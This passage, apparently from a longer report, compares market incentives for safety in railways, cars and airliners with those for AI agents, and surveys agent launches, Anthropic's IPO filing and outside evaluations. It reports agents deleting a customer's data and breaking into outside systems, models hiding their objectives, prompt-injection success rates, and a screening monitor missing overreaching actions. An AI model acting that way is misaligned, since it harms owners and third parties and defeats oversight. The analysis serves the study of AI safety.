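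Makers also design for the test itself. *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* points out that the government runs its frontal crash test at 35 miles per hour, although about 98% of frontal crashes are slower. A structure stiff enough for the test may not be the best one for an ordinary crash. In 2016 IIHS repeated its small-overlap test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well.

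Car ratings also measured little of the danger a car posed to people outside it. The economist Michelle White estimated in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004) that for each fatal crash that occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others occur. Buyers demand safety for themselves, so a family can reasonably buy a heavy vehicle for protection even though it puts everybody else at greater risk.

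### Jet airliners

Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which kill customers and crews and destroy property. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began passenger service in 1952, when its competitors all had propellers. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets while engineers changed every part they thought might have failed. The engineers had not found the cause when flights resumed in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

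Britain then grounded the Comet. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights, until metal fatigue tore the cabin open. An improved Comet entered service in October 1958, the same month as Boeing's 707. Airlines bought more than 800 of the 707s, while de Havilland built 114 Comets of all versions.

The accidents set de Havilland back four years and badly damaged its reputation, but they don't fully explain Boeing's success. The 707 also carried more passengers and cost less to run per seat. And because a government took the Comet out of service after the Naples crash, it is unclear whether customers would have kept flying in it.

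Share prices give a more general measure. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that a fatal crash reduced the value of an American airline's shares by about 1% on average, much less than the crash cost society. They found little sign that passengers avoided the airline afterwards, at least before the US deregulated air travel in 1978. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that shares fell significantly when the airline was at fault, but not when it wasn't. Andrew Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that manufacturers' shares fell when the aircraft itself came under suspicion.

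Investors therefore punish the company they hold responsible, which they can do because investigators publish the causes of crashes. The small average loss suggests that passengers' fear is only part of what keeps airlines safe. Insurers and regulators also apply pressure, as do pilots, who are on board themselves.

Market pressure for safety didn't prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing was competing with a more efficient Airbus and wanted pilots to be able to fly the MAX without new simulator training, which would have cost its customers money. It added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and didn't describe that software in the pilots' manual, so airlines didn't know about the danger and couldn't refuse it. Regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash. The grounding lasted 20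 months in the United States and cost Boeing around $20 billion, but airlines soon ordered hundreds more of the corrected aircraft.

### Where markets favoured safety

Markets favoured safety in these industries when buyers could see the harm, trace it to a design and expect to suffer it themselves.

| Equipment | Who bore most of the harm | What buyers could see | What changed the design |
|---|---|---|---|
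| Reactors | The public and plant owners | Very little, because severe accidents were rare | Naval work and subsidy, mostly for reasons other than safety |
| Freight couplers and brakes | Trainmen | Frequent injuries with an obvious cause | An industry standard, then federal law |
| Cars | Occupants and other road users | Crashes, but not how much the design mattered | Federal standards and published tests |
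| Airliners | Passengers, crews and airlines | Crashes and, after an investigation, their causes | Investigation, grounding and redesign |

Railways are the clearest test because the same companies bought equipment for both passengers and workers. Everybody knew that link-and-pin couplers injured trainmen's hands, but the railways paid for little of the harm. The comparison is imperfect because freight cars needed compatible couplers, which would have slowed the adoption of safer ones even if each death had cost the railways ten times as much.

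The car market in 1956 shows that the market doesn't necessarily favor safer designs even when buyers bear the harm themselves. Crash tests later gave buyers part of the information they had lacked about how design affects injuries, and carmakers responded. The 737 MAX fits the same pattern, because Boeing suffered commercially only after the fault was known. Neither the accident record nor the price of nuclear reactors reflected the risk to the public. Reactors are the weakest test, though, because governments had so much influence that the outcome might have been the same even if that risk had been reflected.

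Four cases can't prove a general rule, especially as they differ in many other ways. Aviation, the best example of buyers punishing danger, is also one of the most heavily regulated industries. Published investigations and certification let airlines and investors tell a dangerous design from an unlucky one, so it is hard to say how the market would have responded without them.

### How far the comparison applies to AI agents

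When an agent destroys its owner's data, as when an airliner crashes, the buyer sees the loss, knows which product caused it and can go elsewhere. This helps explain why Replit separated test databases from live ones so soon after its agent deleted a customer's data. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is more like the link-and-pin coupler, because the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. Strangers are in a worse position than the trainmen, who knew who had hurt them and whose unions campaigned for the law. The people whose health system an OpenAI agent entered in June 2026 had no connection with OpenAI and learned of the breach only months later.

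The comparison is less reliable on timing. American railways had over a million freight cars and took seven years to comply with the Safety Appliance Act. An AI vendor can change every customer's agent in a day, so a legal requirement or a demand from buyers could take effect much faster. A bad update can also reach a thousand retailers overnight, whereas a bad door latch at Ford would have spread one new car at a time.

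Rapid replacement also makes it harder to learn from accidents. An airliner type may fly for 30 years, so the lessons from an early crash stay useful for most of its life. An agent's model may be replaced after a few months, before most retailers would see a rare disaster, and the next model may fail in different ways. A limit in the scaffold, such as a payment cap, can stay the same through many changes of model, so it can build up a track record as an aircraft part does.

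Agents also lack aviation's system for recording failures. Airliners carry flight recorders, and independent investigators examine almost every fatal crash. Agent developers have mostly decided for themselves which incidents to look for and publish. Without a count of both failures and tasks, buyers can't compare one agent's record with another's, and investors can't penalize developers for failures as they penalized airlines for causing crashes.

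Published tests could replace some of that missing record, as they did for cars, but they would go out of date sooner because fraudsters look for whatever an agent's tests left out, while a concrete barrier doesn't adapt to stronger cars. Developers could also train for the test, much as some carmakers seem to have strengthened the side that IIHS hit. Testers could reduce this problem by changing the tasks often and keeping them secret until the results are published.

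Even a perfect test would protect outsiders only if it measured harm to them. Suppose a rating counted wrong refunds and lost data but not intrusions into other companies' systems. A vendor could earn the top score with an agent that was excellent for its owner but dangerous to everyone else, just as a heavy SUV can earn five stars while endangering people in other cars. Buyers would have little reason to complain, so a tester, insurer or regulator would have to insist that the rating include harm to others.

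Some protections for AI agents have the same compatibility problem as freight cars. For example, an agent could carry a digital identity showing which company is responsible for it, so that a website could trace any damage to that company. This works only when both the agent and the website support it. If a tenth of agents and a tenth of websites do, and they meet at random, the system covers 1% of their encounters, so neither side gains much by adopting it first. A common deadline would help, as it did for the railways.

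## What AI companies have chosen to build and sell

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how often an agent asks for approval, what it remembers and which systems it can reach. Their products therefore show what they thought would sell, and sometimes what they thought was too risky to sell.

### From chat to teams of agents

These are the main launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, together with OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger.

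| Product | Default approval | Task length and memory | Access and safeguards at launch | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | None needed, since it only answered | One conversation, no memory of earlier ones | No outside access; a filter for harmful requests | To learn from users' feedback |
| Computer use (Anthropic, October 2024) | Up to the developer who builds on it | Dozens of steps, sometimes hundreds; no lasting memory | Any program on the screen; Anthropic advised an isolated virtual machine | To automate repetitive work |
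| Project Mariner (Google, December 2024) | Asks before purchases and similar steps | One task in the open browser tab | The browser; trusted testers only | To explore how people and agents work together |
| Operator (OpenAI, January 2025) | Asks before placing an order or sending an email | One web task; saved preferences | A remote browser; users type their own passwords | To save time on everyday tasks |
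| Claude Code (Anthropic, February 2025) | Asks before editing files or running commands | Some tasks that take a person over 45 minutes; notes in a project file | The user's own files and command line | To learn how developers use Claude |
| Codex (OpenAI, May 2025) | Works alone; the user reviews the finished code | 1–30 minutes; instructions in a project file | A copy of the code on an isolated cloud computer without internet | To take over repetitive, well-defined tasks |
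| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Asks before consequential actions | Multi-step tasks; memory off | A virtual computer and linked accounts; refuses bank transfers | To combine research and action in one product |
| Antigravity (Google, November 2025) | The user picks a setting; the recommended one lets the agent decide when to ask | Several coding tasks at once; saves useful notes | Editor, command line and browser; lists of allowed and forbidden commands | To let developers work at the level of whole tasks |
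| OpenClaw (Steinberger, November 2025) | Mostly acts without asking | Runs continuously; keeps notes indefinitely | The owner's computer, messages and accounts; optional sandbox | None, as it was a free personal project |
| Cowork (Anthropic, January 2026) | Asks before significant actions | Multi-step office tasks; no memory between sessions | Folders the user selects, inside a virtual machine | People were already using Claude Code for office work |
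| Codex app (OpenAI, February 2026) | Asks before using the network or leaving its folder | Several agents in parallel, some on a schedule | The user's project; sandbox on by default | To help people direct many agents |
| Agent teams (Anthropic, February 2026) | Same as Claude Code | Several agents share one large job | Same as Claude Code; off by default | To speed up work that divides into independent parts |

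The products' access and the length of their tasks grew the most. Most of the products still have an approval step, but in the coding agents it comes later. An Operator user approves an order before it is placed, while a Codex user sees the code only when it is finished. A late check works for code because nobody has to use the finished code, but it would be useless for an email that has already been sent.

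The defaults also make agents look more closely supervised than they are. Anthropic's Claude Code has a setting, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that skips every permission request. A company can therefore sell a single product that is cautious or autonomous depending on the setting the customer chooses. If the agent deletes something important, the company can point to the warning in the setting's name.

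Developers have since replaced many user approvals with technical limits. In October 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that confines it to chosen folders and websites, and reported that this cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. In March 2026 it added an "auto mode", in which a second model screens the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's stated reason was that users were already approving 93% of requests.

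In Anthropic's tests, the screening model missed nine of 52 real actions (17%) that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic offered the mode as a safer choice for people who would otherwise skip all the checks, but still advised careful review for high-stakes work.

In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork into Claude.ai, its chat product. The company describes users moving "from a simple question to complex, multi-step tasks" within one conversation (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer no longer has to choose between buying a tool and buying an agent. The retailer's clerk could ask whether a refund is valid and, in the next message, ask the same system to pay it. The commenter on Armstrong's essay worried about a path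 much like this, where each small addition of agency seems like a good idea at the time.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and a week later it added its third-quarter results to the filing. Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, so the filing is better evidence than a product announcement, though the company still chooses what to emphasise.

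The revenue figures below come from two articles by Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 were calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ million | Growth over the previous quarter | Some of Anthropic's launches |
|---|---|---|---|
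| Q1 2025 | 376 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code preview |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 109% | Claude 4, Claude Code general release |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 76% | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% | Opus 4.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 132% | Cowork preview, Opus 4.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% | Opus 4.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 47% | Start of the Cowork and Claude.ai merger |

Anthropic earns this money from subscriptions and per-token usage fees. Long tasks use more tokens, so they bring in more in usage fees. At $15 per million tokens, a 500-token answer brings in less than a cent, while an agent that writes a million tokens brings in $15. A vendor that charges per token therefore has a reason to sell agents even if customers get no more value from each token.

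Price cuts, however, reduce a vendor's revenue at first. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 had reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers would have to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same, so a vendor gains from cheaper agents only if people delegate more to them.

Much of the demand seems to come from programming. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that business customers are moving from direct model access to products such as Claude Code and Cowork. But users of Anthropic's enterprise plan who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, which would pay for under 40 minutes of work by an employee who costs $120 an hour.

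Lorica also doubts that programmers are typical customers. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies often write more of it, but an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims to process. Anthropic's revenue is therefore weak evidence that other trades want long-running agents. Anthropic reports that Cowork's early adoption outpaced Claude Code's, but Cowork started with a much larger customer base. Anthropic's revenue in the quarter Cowork launched was more than 12 times what it had been when Claude Code came out.

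Anthropic also has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, points out that many customers pay by usage without multiyear commitments, while Anthropic owes its suppliers minimum payments however little capacity it uses. Some of these contracts are easy to leave, including the large one with SpaceX, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Under the rest, Anthropic must pay for computers even when they sit idle, so it gains from almost any product that keeps customers' agents running.

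A few large customers could still push Anthropic toward safer products. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. If one of them insisted on tighter permissions or better logs, Anthropic would have a strong reason to build them, and smaller customers might then get the same features at no extra charge.

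### Competition and AI that builds AI

Models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Lorica concludes that the company can't easily slow down development, because customers move to newer models quickly and a cut in research would give competitors an opening. Part of that 80% may result from vendors' own decisions to make new models the default and retire old ones. Either way, a developer that skipped a generation would soon lose most of its current sales.

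In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, interprets Anthropic's S-1 filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, which the company calls "closing the loop". He notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this, and concludes that it won't slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does. This is the position of a firm in the race models, where one developer's restraint mostly changes who wins.

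Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warns that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce weaknesses into its systems or into the training of future models. In November it added that AI might "imminently" speed up progress enough to meet its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which would trigger extra safety rules.

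Customers have very little influence over the agents that AI developers use internally. A retailer can refuse an agent that pays refunds without approval, but it can't see how many approvals Anthropic's agents must get when they train the next model. The developer is both the vendor and the buyer of these internal agents, and it gains time on its rivals by using them.

### Whether safety sells

Rijo reports that Anthropic attributes its appeal to businesses partly to Claude's training to follow written rules about safety and honesty. A retailer, for example, has good reason to want an honest agent that stays within its limits, since a dishonest one would cost the retailer money. This kind of safety overlaps heavily with reliability and is easier to sell than other kinds.

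In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that highly autonomous systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before. Anthropic also says its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. It doubts that the whole insurance industry would have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe.

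Nolan calls these warnings perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company about to sell shares, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplays both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. They may both be right. Broad warnings protect a company from shareholders who might later claim they weren't told, but a promise to give up profits could deter investors. The warnings are therefore good evidence that Anthropic knows about the risks, but they don't reliably show how much it will spend on reducing them.

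Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't force the company to drop an expensive precaution, though customers can still refuse to pay for it.

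### How many agents come with published safety tests

The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using public documents and correspondence with developers. It classed 13 as operating at the highest levels of autonomy, and found that developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those 13: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30 agents, it found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 it found no information on testing by outsiders.

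A developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so the index measures disclosure rather than safety. Many developers also build on another company's model and may rely on that company's tests, which would miss any danger that comes from the scaffold.

All four agents with published evaluations came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which already published safety reports on their models. The other agents sold well enough to be in the index without published evaluations. If most buyers had insisted on seeing test results, more developers would presumably have published some. The index covers the market up to the end of 2025. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their new models, so it is now harder to tell how much they would have disclosed voluntarily.

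### Restraint and its likely causes

Companies have also held products back. Their stated reasons aren't always the real ones, but it helps to ask who would have been harmed by a release and who would have paid for the product.

In August 2025, Anthropic let only 1,000 subscribers try its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for the agent to follow. In Anthropic's tests, these attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without defences and 11.2% with them. A successful attack could empty a customer's inbox, and the customer would know which product was responsible, so ordinary commercial caution is enough to explain why Anthropic delayed a wider release. By December, the agent was available to all paying subscribers. OpenAI showed similar caution when it launched ChatGPT agent without memory, since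 an attacker could have tricked the agent into revealing what it remembered.

Law seems to explain some regional restrictions. OpenAI left the European Economic Area and Switzerland out of the initial launches of Operator and, later, ChatGPT agent. The software was no more dangerous in Europe than in the United States, so European rules are the most likely cause. The delays lasted weeks or months, and they didn't lead OpenAI to design a more supervised agent for Europe.

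Customer demand and current law explain less about Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws, and asked them to use it to repair important software. Plenty of other customers would have paid for it, and the harm from a general release would have fallen mostly on third parties. Concern about that harm is therefore a plausible reason for the restriction, though Anthropic also had its reputation to protect. The company was also short of computing capacity, so a narrow release may have been cheaper. Because Anthropic limited who could use the model rather than how much it did alone, the case is weak evidence about demand for supervised designs.

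Anthropic also gave up business in a dispute with the Pentagon that did concern autonomy. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

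Conviction best explains Anthropic's refusal, since it angered a major customer and no law required it. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so any such loss was small compared with its growth. A reputation for keeping to its principles may have won it some customers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Trump's order and said the agreement included similar limits. A vendor that refuses can therefore lose a sale while the buyer still gets AI from another vendor.

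Enforcing its rules on ordinary customers may be a less dramatic sacrifice for Anthropic. Fried reports that 5–7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, about $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms. Anthropic loses some of that revenue when it cuts those customers off. But outside experts suspect that many of them were using Claude's answers to train rival models, in which case Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stop them.

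The newest form of restraint is giving outside evaluators internal access. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

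The timing suggests that the companies were concerned about their reputations. Both had recently disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, and Anthropic's announcement came 11 days before its share filing. OpenAI's followed a month later, as one would expect if neither company wanted to look less open than the other. Still, a company concerned only with appearances could have chosen evaluators with much less access. Unlike customers, evaluators inside the company may be able to see how it supervises its internal agents. If they publish what they find, buyers, insurers and regulators can act on it. The evaluators can't stop a release.

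### Whether better models or users' demand came first

Agents may have spread because models became good enough to do long tasks, in which case autonomy should jump when a new model comes out. Or they may have spread because customers kept asking for more autonomy, in which case it should rise with users' experience and spending.

Two open-source agents, released almost three years apart, show that demand alone wasn't enough to keep people using agents. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, which ran the model in a loop to pursue whatever goal the user typed in. More than 100,000 people bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub within about a month, but it often got stuck repeating itself, and few people found a lasting use for it. OpenClaw passed 100,000 bookmarks in early 2026, and many people gave it access to their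 email and kept it running. Both programs were free and easy to install, so the obvious difference is that the newer models could complete the tasks people gave them.

OpenClaw also suggests that autonomy doesn't increase only when models improve. It ran on models that had been on sale for weeks or months, often the same ones that asked for permission in their makers' own products. The difference was the scaffold. Steinberger released one with few restrictions, and many people wanted it even though its documentation warned that no setup was perfectly secure. OpenAI responded quickly, hiring Steinberger in February 2026, and the project moved to a foundation.

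In Anthropic's usage data, the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases and experienced users approved fewer actions, which also fits the demand explanation. The launch of Cowork, seven weeks after Anthropic's latest major model, fits it too, because the company said it built Cowork in response to people already using a coding agent for other work.

Other launches can't show which explanation is right, because companies announced the products and models together. Claude Code launched on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Antigravity with Gemini 3, and agent teams with Opus 4.6. A jump in autonomy on any of those days could have come from the model, the new product or the publicity.

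Revenue is a little more informative, although it measures spending rather than autonomy. Anthropic's growth slowed through 2025 while it released several better models, then sped up sharply in early 2026. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, thinks new models are the key to faster growth. Opus 4.5 came out in late November, so most of its effect would have come in the following quarter, but Cowork also launched that quarter, which makes their effects on revenue hard to separate.

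The slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 is clearer evidence that model quality affects demand. Mowshowitz attributes it largely to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors', since users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. A theory based only on experienced users' growing trust would not predict the slowdown, because those users had not lost experience over the summer. Other possible causes include seasonal patterns and the difficulty of growing by 144% for a second quarter in a row. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) notes that costs also rose, but that is better evidence about the price of computing than about demand.

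The two explanations also aren't independent. Developers train their models for work that customers pay for. Programmers bought coding agents, the revenue paid for more training on code, and the next models were better at long programming tasks. A later rise in autonomy would then seem to be caused by the model, even though demand had shaped the model. Developers also wanted agents that could do the developers' own research, which would have had the same effect without any outside customer.

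Better data could separate the short-term effects of the model, user experience and default settings. Suppose that after a new model came out, newcomers to Claude Code let it act without manual approval in 30% of their first-week sessions, instead of the usual 20% or so. They would have had no time to build trust, so the likely cause would be the model or its reputation. If newcomers still started at 20% and reached 40% only after hundreds of sessions, experience would explain more. A vendor could also give randomly chosen customers different default settings on the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic have the records to make these comparisons, and the evaluators now inside both companies could ask for them.
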